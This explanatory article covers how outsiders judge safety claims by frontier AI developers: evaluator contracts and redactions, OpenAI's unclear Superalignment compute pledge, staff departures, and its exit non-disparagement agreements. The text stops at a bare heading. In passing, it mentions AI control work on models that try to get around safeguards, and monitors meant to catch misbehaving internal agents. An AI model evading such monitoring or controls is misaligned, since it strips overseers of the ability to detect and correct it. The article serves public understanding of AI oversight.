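# Credibility and disclosure between frontier AI developers and outside safety researchers

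## How outsiders learn about safety work inside an AI company

A handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These companies employ safety teams, whose main job is to study or reduce the risks of the company's own models. They also hold most of the evidence about that work's progress: test results, training data, logs of the AI agents that run inside the company, and records of who decided to release a model and why. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) concluded that nobody has a fuller picture of a model's capabilities and risks than its developer. Outsiders depend on what a company publishes, what it lets invited evaluators report, what its staff say, what journalists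 uncover and what the law requires it to disclose.

The people involved want different things from disclosure. A developer wants customers, investors and governments to believe that its models are safe, and it wants rivals to learn as little as possible about how it builds them. Its safety staff may want outsiders to understand the risks they work on, but they rely on the company for their salaries and for compute, the processor time for their experiments. Outside evaluators, independently owned organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, want deep access and freedom to publish. Bommasani and colleagues point out that governments need the information to decide what AI to buy, to write workable rules and to direct limited enforcement at the right targets. Journalists want facts that a company would rather keep private. As for the public, *Key Institutional Considerations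 for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 percent of Americans favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed as a result.

### What companies publish

Most of what outsiders know comes from the developer itself. It usually publishes a system card with each new model, which reports its tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish a risk report, an argument about how much risk their models pose. The company chooses the tests, the wording and the timing of release. Once the model is on sale, anyone can check some of the test results by rerunning the tests, but outsiders can't check the company's description of how it supervises its own agents in this way.

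How much a company discloses depends mainly on its own priorities, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the third edition of an annual scoring exercise, gave developers an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Part of that fall may have occurred because the researchers changed the criteria and added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. Bommasani and colleagues cite figures from the previous edition, in which developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they do to reduce them.

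### Evaluators under contract

Two outside evaluators appear in many of the disputes since 2023. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began inside the Alignment Research Center as ARC Evals and took its present name in December 2023. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, is best known for its work on AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even when a model tries to get around them. According to its overview, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, it also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

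An outside evaluator can check things that readers cannot, but its contract determines how much of the result readers see. METR's contracts have changed considerably. In early 2023, it tested GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement. METR later objected to people calling this work an audit because it had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. OpenAI also had not given it the final version of GPT-4 or the ability to train the model further for the tests.

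Some later agreements required METR to submit reports for the company's approval. By the time of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had given up that right over the joint text. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. They could still redact material from the report before publication, and METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn midway without the public knowing. METR added that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", an admission that is easier to believe because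 an evaluator gains nothing by making it.

Redaction does less damage when a reviewer has read the full text, because readers still get an opinion from someone who has seen the missing passages. Anthropic showed METR the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's March review discusses what the public version leaves out (METR, 2026).

All this happens at the company's invitation. METR lists 22 risk assessments between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 19 of them as partnerships with a developer. The other three, done without company involvement, assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a developer that opts in to a test controls its terms, whether or not it also pays for the test. Evaluators typically get limited access and technical information,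 and little time, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

### Staff, leavers and leaks

Employees know things that system cards do not contain, and each decides alone whether to speak. Two kinds of contract term limit what they can say. A non-disclosure agreement covers information, so a former employee bound only by one may not share unpublished test results but may call the company reckless based on its public documents. They can also give outsiders a judgement without the evidence for it. A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, even criticism based only on public information. If a former employee who signed one is silent, outsiders cannot tell whether they have no complaints or are not allowed to voice them.

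Evaluators' staff face milder restrictions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy under which employees may comment on a developer only from public information and should avoid sweeping statements about it except in official communications. The policy applies to praise as well as criticism, so it is a confidentiality rule. But it means that some of the best-informed people outside a company are not supposed to say in conversation what they think of it overall.

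A whistleblower is a worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to a superior, an authority or the public, and who risks retaliation such as dismissal or demotion. Bommasani and colleagues note that many existing laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Yet a developer that releases a model against its own safety policy may have broken no law. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee raise a suspected violation internally, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no guarantee of anonymity or protection from retaliation in it. When an employee goes public, the company can check the statement against its records the same day, but everyone else needs a document, a second witness, or a court or regulator with the power to demand either.

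If the employee goes to a journalist instead, the source and an editor decide what is published, and readers usually don't learn the source's name or motive. In October 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Both companies had endorsed editorial independence for evaluators the month before. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new to it. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the full text. Anthropic thus confirmed part of the leak, while OpenAI disputed the extent of the control. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information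 without the company's consent. The contract doesn't prove what the companies wanted in the new talks, but it is stronger evidence than either anonymous account.

### Reports required by law

A legislature can choose which topics a company must report on. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires yearly independent audits, which Kalkar and colleagues say start in 2028. The developer still writes the framework and hires the auditor, as the passages quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) show. California's SB 813, which followed in September, creates a state designation for verification organisations but does not require any developer to use one.

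Some mandatory or semi-official reporting never reaches the public directly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that signed the European Union's non-binding code of practice for general-purpose AI committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. The office can question the company about a report, but citizens and researchers learn of it only if the office or the company tells them.

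### Verification and legitimate secrecy

Suppose a developer says its monitoring system catches AI agents that misbehave inside the company. To check this, an outsider would need the monitor, a sample of the agents' logs, the list of cases the monitor flagged and a record of what staff did about them. The public product includes none of these. Charnock and colleagues explain that most outside evaluators have tested models through an external software interface, so these evaluators could not see how a model behaves within the developer's own systems. In 2026 METR and Redwood began to send employees to work inside developers as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems and staff, which partly solves this problem.

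Outsiders face other difficulties even with good access. Readers of a system card see the tests the company chose to report and cannot tell how many it left out. Findings also go out of date, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should reassess a model whenever the developer deploys an updated version.

A company's public statements can differ widely from what it knows. Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as uncertain or speculative. They use this example to argue that publication alone is too weak a safeguard, and that someone independent has to verify what companies publish. The example is not evidence that any AI developer has done what ExxonMobil did.

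Companies have sound reasons to withhold some information. A full account of how a model was trained would give a rival the results of years of work. An exact description of a vulnerability in a monitoring system helps anyone who wants to exploit it, and METR found several such vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March 2026. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may produce text that nobody should publish. Incident logs and internal messages name individual employees, who have a claim to privacy.

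In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, sixteen companies promised public transparency except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted in Belfield (2025), *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*). In practice, each company weighs this for itself. Bommasani and colleagues suggest narrower rules, arguing that developers can describe risks in general terms without harming security, lose little by publishing what competitors already know, and can give commercially sensitive material to the government in confidence. The hardest information to handle is both valuable to a rival and necessary for judging the risk. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Outsiders cannot tell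 whether a redaction protects a secret or the company's reputation.

### Four tests for an account

Outsiders can rarely inspect the evidence, so they have to judge the account and the person who gives it. Four tests help, and they apply equally to companies, critics and evaluators.

1. Did the speaker have direct access? Someone who ran the test, read the contract or sat in the meeting has it. A senior title is no substitute, and access to one team's work does not extend to another's.
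2. Is the claim specific enough to be wrong? A date, a quantity or a named system gives other people something to contradict.
3. What did making the claim cost the speaker? A person may give up a job, shares or a working relationship, or take on legal risk. Cost is a sign of sincerity, and sincere people can be mistaken.
4. Does independent evidence support it? A document counts, and so does a second witness with separate access. Two newspapers that quote the same unnamed person count as one source.

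The fourth test matters most. A self-serving statement that a company risks little by making is still credible if an evaluator with access to the logs confirms it. A resignation letter may remain unconfirmed even if it cost its writer a fortune. An account that fails the tests has not been established, but it may still be true.

Suppose an engineer resigns from a developer, forfeits her unvested shares and writes: "I ran the monitoring of our coding agents. We switched it off from 3 to 12 March, and the agents kept working." An outside evaluator who has the logs then publishes the same nine-day gap. Her statement passes all four tests. Suppose also that a spokesman at the same company, who has never worked with the monitoring system, announces that "safety is at the heart of everything we do". His statement fails all four, because he had no direct access, no fact could contradict his claim,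 he gave up nothing to make it and he offered no evidence. A rival's remark that "everyone knows their safety work is a sham" would fail for the same reasons.

### The cases by date

- 2023 to 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promised 20 percent of its compute
- 2023 to 2026: researchers who move between companies and outside evaluators
- 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter
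- 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams
- 2025 to 2026: laws that protect staff who disclose risks
- 2025 to 2026: proposals for audits and standard disclosures
- 2026: resignations and staff warnings at OpenAI and Anthropic
- 2026: OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers
- March to November 2026: outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI
- July to August 2026: the Hugging Face breach and its investigation

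## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the promised 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a safety team called Superalignment and promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team was meant to solve. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, and people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune that the team had never received the compute. OpenAI had worded the promise so loosely that even the team did not know how much compute it had been promised, according to one of those people.

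Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), starts with a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training models. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Sutskever and Leike expected it to fail with superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, which they thought could arrive within the decade.

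The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems step by step. It would train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and study whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't. It would automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to test whether its methods caught them. All of this work needs a lot of compute, so a shortage would have hurt this team more than one that mainly wrote policy.

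Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and admitted that they might fail. They defined success in a footnote as evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, so the team could not have claimed success without showing outsiders its work. Leike tweeted that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Other staff remained responsible for the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT.

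### What OpenAI promised

The pledge appears twice in the announcement. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment. To check the promise, an outsider would have needed three details that neither version gives.

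OpenAI's announcement does not make clear which compute the 20 percent refers to. "To date" seems to fix the baseline at July 2023 and exclude anything the company bought later. But "secured" might cover only the processors OpenAI was already using, or also capacity it had under contract for later years. The announcement gives no total for either.

The period is just as unclear, and the pledge sets no schedule. If "over the next four years" describes the spending, OpenAI could take until mid-2027 to provide a fixed amount of compute. If it describes the compute, the baseline includes compute OpenAI had already arranged to receive in those years, which could make the commitment far larger.

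The last question is what would count as use. OpenAI promised the compute to a problem and called the team its "chief basic research bet" on it, but also expected many other teams to contribute, so the compute those teams used on the problem could count towards the 20 percent. Some work would be hard to classify. For example, training a model to find mistakes in another model's code helps people supervise AI systems and also improves coding products.

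Other people left out much of this detail when they repeated the promise. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* kept the baseline, describing the pledge as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), law professor Peter Salib described it as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources for the team, without mentioning a baseline date or other teams. Leike had used a similar shorthand at the launch, when he tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

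The differences are large because AI companies add compute quickly. A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute in its first year and triples the amount every year, reaching 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the next three. It promises 20 percent to safety research. The table shows what the researchers would receive under four interpretations of that promise.

| What the invented company means by "20 percent" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of year 4's compute |
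|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of year one's compute, spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.19% |
| A fifth of year one's compute, most of it delivered at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.63% |
| A fifth of year one's compute, granted again every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0.74% |
| A fifth of each year's own compute | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The researchers would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous interpretation of the promise as under the least generous. The company could keep its word by spreading a fifth of its year-one compute evenly over time, in which case the researchers would get less than 0.2 percent of the compute it has in year four.

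OpenAI's own staff also seem to have been unsure how to interpret the 20 percent pledge. The Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that OpenAI never set clear metrics for the 20 percent. OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent each year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

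Outsiders have the most difficulty checking a pledge when delivery comes late. A company that plans to deliver most of the compute in year four can give its researchers almost nothing until then without anyone being able to show that it has broken the promise. OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, with more than three years of the pledge left.

OpenAI could have avoided most of this by publishing a yearly schedule and a rule for which work counted. It had a commercial reason to keep the baseline secret, but the schedule and the rule would have revealed much less. They would also have let the team's members say publicly whether OpenAI was on track.

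### The leaders leave

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, and the board soon rehired Altman. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part and left the board. He remained an employee until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said that he never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after November. According to other reports at the time, he was co-leading the team remotely.

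The team kept publishing for a while. In December 2023 it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. The experiments were a small-scale version of the problem people would face in controlling superintelligence.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across most tasks, "that is both safe and beneficial". Leike followed within days and criticized the company in posts on X on 17 May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, also quote him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time,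 until they "reached a breaking point". He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get enough compute, which made its research harder and harder to do.

OpenAI then told the roughly 25 people still on the team that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI would fold the team's work into its broader research. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that some of the team's members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, so some of the research probably survived. But outsiders can ask about a separate team's budget and leaders. Once OpenAI had spread the members across other groups, it became much harder to tell how much work on superintelligence was left.

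Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also described a different approach, which put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building and less on theoretical work for much more powerful systems. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step". This is a defensible research strategy, because researchers can run experiments on a model that exists. But the passages Kahn reported include nothing about compute, which was Leike's most concrete complaint and the one OpenAI could most easily have answered with a number.

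Leike ran the team, so he knew what it had asked for and what it got. He gave up a senior post to make his claim, though he soon found another at Anthropic. His claim is less specific than it sounds in many retellings. "Sometimes" and "the past few months" don't establish how often or exactly when the team was short of compute, and the posts that Fortune quoted contain no amount and no mention of the 20 percent. The posts are good evidence that the team was short of compute at times, but outsiders have to rely on other people's accounts for evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

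### The refused requests

Kahn published his article on 21 May 2024, four days after Leike's posts. He had spoken to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. None of them let him use their names, because they feared losing their jobs, OpenAI shares they had already earned, or both. The exit agreements OpenAI used at the time put departing employees' shares at risk.

According to these people, OpenAI divided its compute among teams and reassessed the budget every quarter. A team that needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra time on graphics processing units, the chips that train and run AI models. They said that Superalignment's regular budget never came close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that managers routinely turned down its flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the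 refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. One person said that the lack of compute forced the team to give up its more ambitious ideas. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

The sources disagreed about when the team began to have trouble getting compute. Five backed Leike's account and said that access got worse after the board crisis. They also thought Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute. If so, the promise may have depended on his influence and lapsed when he lost it. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would make it hard to see when OpenAI ever treated the pledge as binding.

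Fortune reported in a headline that OpenAI "never delivered" the 20 percent. Its sources all agreed that the team never received anything close to a fifth of the July 2023 compute. That would break the promise if OpenAI owed the whole fifth at once, or a fifth every year. But if OpenAI owed 5 percent a year, it could have kept its promise without the team ever receiving close to 20 percent. The article doesn't give a figure for what the team did receive, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI met that smaller obligation.

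To work out a percentage, someone also has to know the total. A researcher on the team would know its budget but might never have seen how much compute the whole company had secured. Kahn describes his sources only as familiar with the team's work, and several of them may have learned about the refusals from the same meetings. Six sources are still much stronger evidence than one, especially since their disagreement on a detail makes it less likely that they had rehearsed a common story.

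OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for compute are stronger evidence than the percentage. If OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its compute for this problem, it should have had some to spare when the main team working on the problem asked. It might have given that compute to other teams working on the same problem, which the wording of the pledge would have allowed, but it never offered Fortune that explanation. OpenAI's internal records of each team's quarterly compute allocation would settle most of the dispute.

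The text of the pledge is public, both of the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike said under his own name that it had struggled for compute. Only anonymous sources have described the size of the shortfall, the refused requests and the lack of a metric, or named the executives who refused the requests. OpenAI probably did not treat the 20 percent as a reserve that the team could draw on. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the wording allows it a defense that outsiders can't refute.

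### What the resignations told outsiders

Salib argued that outsiders could learn something from the departures even without figures. For a researcher who thinks advanced AI is extremely dangerous, he wrote, OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work, because it had the best models to study and the money to study them. Such a researcher would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its support for the work. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because in that case Sutskever and Leike were skilled enough to have moved to equally prestigious jobs making OpenAI's models more capable. He also thought closing such a team within a year was irresponsible even if OpenAI's views about the danger had honestly changed.

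The argument fits Leike fairly well, since he gave the same reason. But he could also do this research at another company, as his move to Anthropic soon showed, so he gave up less by leaving than Salib assumed.

It fits Sutskever much less well. When he left, he praised OpenAI's prospects of building safe AGI. In October 2025 he testified under oath in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another OpenAI cofounder, had brought against the company and Altman. According to CTech, he said, "Ultimately, I had a big new vision," which he thought would suit a new company better. That company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion by then. A founder with a new idea and willing investors has a reason to leave whether or not his old employer neglects safety.

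Sutskever was harsher about Altman when he testified at the trial in May 2026 than he had been in his friendly farewell of 2024. He had spent a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, in a document that he had earlier said ran to 52 pages, and he told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI (The Star, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). The farewell was therefore a poor guide to his opinion of Altman. Outsiders can learn little from such statements, because people who leave a company have many reasons to be gracious in public.

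### How many safety staff left in 2024

More people left over the summer. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told the reporter Sharon Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of AGI, and that only about 16 of them remained. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported his figures as a loss of nearly half.

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, so he had known many of the people he was counting. He had been gone for about four months when he gave the estimate, but he still had friends there who worked on AGI safety. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at either number. For the figure of 30, he chose to count only people concerned with future, much more powerful systems, which left out staff who worked on the safety of OpenAI's current models.

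The names in the article make the estimate more plausible. Goldman lists eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, another cofounder, and Collin Burns. Adding Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo himself makes eleven. Salib had already named Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, which makes twelve, two fewer than Kokotajlo's estimate requires. Nobody published the full list of 30, so some of the twelve may not be on it, but the names show that many people did leave.

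His explanation of why they left is weaker. He told Goldman that he could not speak to the reasoning behind every resignation, but suspected the others shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He described people "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. Some may have left for better offers, or because their managers had gone. The article gives no departure rate for the rest of OpenAI, so readers can't tell how unusual 47 percent was.

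OpenAI did not comment at first but then sent a statement, which Fortune added to its article the next day. A spokesperson said that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and believed in its scientific approach to risk. The statement neither disputed Kokotajlo's estimate nor gave a headcount. OpenAI could easily have corrected a wrong number, which is a mild reason to think the estimate was about right, but companies often refuse to discuss staffing.

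But OpenAI had also created a committee in May to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and in August it had appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought that fears about AGI were exaggerated. If they were right, the loss of half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff mattered less than Kokotajlo believed.

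Kokotajlo also said there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. This claim matters more to people outside the company because, if it is true, OpenAI's published research understated what its researchers were worried about. He is a single witness who had left the company, and the article names no paper that was blocked or changed.

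### The 2026 trial

Several people from this period testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. According to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the start, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", so the jury did not have to decide whether OpenAI had kept its compute promise.

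Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate OpenAI team that studied readiness for AGI, testified for Musk's side on 7 May that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she was there. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and also disband Superalignment. But in May 2024, Fortune and Bloomberg had both reported the end of Superalignment within days of Leike's resignation. Their reports are better evidence for the date, because the journalists wrote them at the time and Campbell was recalling events from well over a year before. She or the newspaper may have conflated the two teams' closures.

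Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products needed massive amounts of compute, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Sutskever and Leike had taken nearly the opposite view in 2023, when they planned to solve alignment by running an automated researcher on as much compute as they could get.

Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a video deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." By her account, even the directors, who had the legal power to oversee and dismiss Altman, could not rely on what he told them. Her testimony concerns the board's dealings with Altman and doesn't show what happened to any team's budget.

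Several of OpenAI's witnesses disputed the claim that the company had given up its safety commitments in pursuit of profit, according to MLex. News came on 18 or 19 May that the jury had rejected Musk's claims, and KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that he planned to appeal.

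## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Fortune's sources on the Superalignment team withheld their names partly because they feared losing OpenAI shares they had already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose those shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms on 17 May, the day Leike posted his complaints. Within a week, OpenAI said it was removing the promise from its standard paperwork.

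### What a departing employee had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity "units" that gave the holder a capped interest in the company's profits, according to The National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026). The units vested gradually, and employees regarded vested units as pay they had already earned. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion at the time, so a departing employee's vested units could be worth millions of dollars.

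Piper's follow-up of 22 May, also in Vox, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Departing employees received a termination letter requiring them to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days to keep any vested units. The accompanying agreement also barred them from ever criticising OpenAI or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

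In practice people could have much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days, which is very little time to find a lawyer and decide whether to risk most of one's savings. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that the company required a signature within the seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, got an email warning that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

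Companies often pay departing staff severance in return for such promises, and a person who values the freedom to speak can turn the money down. Employees who signed OpenAI's agreement only got to keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. One who refused and hired a lawyer received a different threat, that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI was a private company, so its staff could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised. Someone excluded from every tender offer would still own the units but might never be able to turn them into money.

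The incorporation documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity gave OpenAI three separate powers, so giving up one would still leave it the others. It could cancel the vested units of anyone who didn't sign a release within 60 days, reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and choose who could sell in a tender offer.

### How the agreements distorted what outsiders heard

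Suppose that 20 people leave a company and ten of them have a serious complaint about its safety work. If they are free to talk, perhaps eight of the ten complain in public. Only two of the 12 who say nothing critical have a complaint, so a leaver's silence is fairly good evidence that they were content. Now suppose that the company makes all 20 sign a non-disparagement agreement and only one person breaks it. Nine of the 19 who say nothing critical now have a complaint. That is 47 percent, almost the same as the 50 percent an outsider would have guessed before anyone left, so silence is no longer useful evidence. The public record shows one critic instead of eight, and because the agreement still allows praise, it also tilts towards the people who liked working there.

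The ban on mentioning the agreement made this worse, because outsiders could not take into account a restriction they didn't know existed. But the ban could not stop people who had signed nothing from saying so, as Cullen O'Keefe did when he noted that he had no non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI. Once some former employees had said this, refusing to answer looked suspicious. William Saunders, a researcher who left in early 2024, answered "no comment" when people asked him why he had left, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. Readers tried to find out whether he was bound by an agreement in an online thread that opened with the question *Can you confirm or deny whether you signed any NDA*.

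In September 2024, four months after OpenAI began to release former staff from their promises, Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions about AGI". His earlier silence had not meant that he had no complaint.

### What Kokotajlo risked

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later estimated how many of OpenAI's safety staff had left, refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* valued the equity he risked losing at about $2 million. He wrote at the time that the equity was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth, and that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

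OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed, so he may have lost nothing. He couldn't have known that when he refused, and the risk he accepted is strong evidence of his sincerity. But he remained bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

### What Altman said he knew

Altman apologised on X the day after the first Vox article. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company's team had noticed it about a month before he wrote.

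The documents make this hard to accept in full. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, thirteen months before his apology, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the 60-day condition in one plain sentence, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, though Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused.

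Gizmodo reported that the papers suggested Altman did know, but they prove only that he approved the power to cancel equity. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and Vox did not publish any message in which he discussed the clause. Kwon has less excuse because his letter was short and clear. The emails to departing staff also weaken the idea that this was an old, forgotten clause. In one, an OpenAI representative explained that the rule applied to everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book", so whoever handled departures knew the policy well and was enforcing it.

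No former employee has publicly contradicted Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity. But the claim is a weak defence, because the threat to take it back made most people sign, so the company had no need to carry it out.

### How OpenAI released former staff

Altman first invited worried former employees to contact him. A few days later, OpenAI wrote to former employees itself. In the memo, which CNBC saw, the company said that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms people had signed. OpenAI also promised to remove such clauses from its standard departure papers.

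OpenAI made one exception, for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kwon repeated the exception in a letter to US senators that summer, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*. A mutual clause is fairer to the person who signs it, but it still keeps outsiders from hearing that person's criticism. OpenAI hasn't said how many people have one. Senior staff are the most likely to have negotiated their own terms, and they often know the most, so outsiders still can't safely interpret a former executive's silence.

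OpenAI was also vague about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This covered people who had joined a rival, but the question was about people who had refused to sign. When the senators asked whether OpenAI would give up the power to keep critics out of these sales, it repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity. OpenAI replaced the old units with ordinary equity when it restructured in October 2025, which may have made some of the 2023 clauses obsolete.

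### The "Right to Warn" letter

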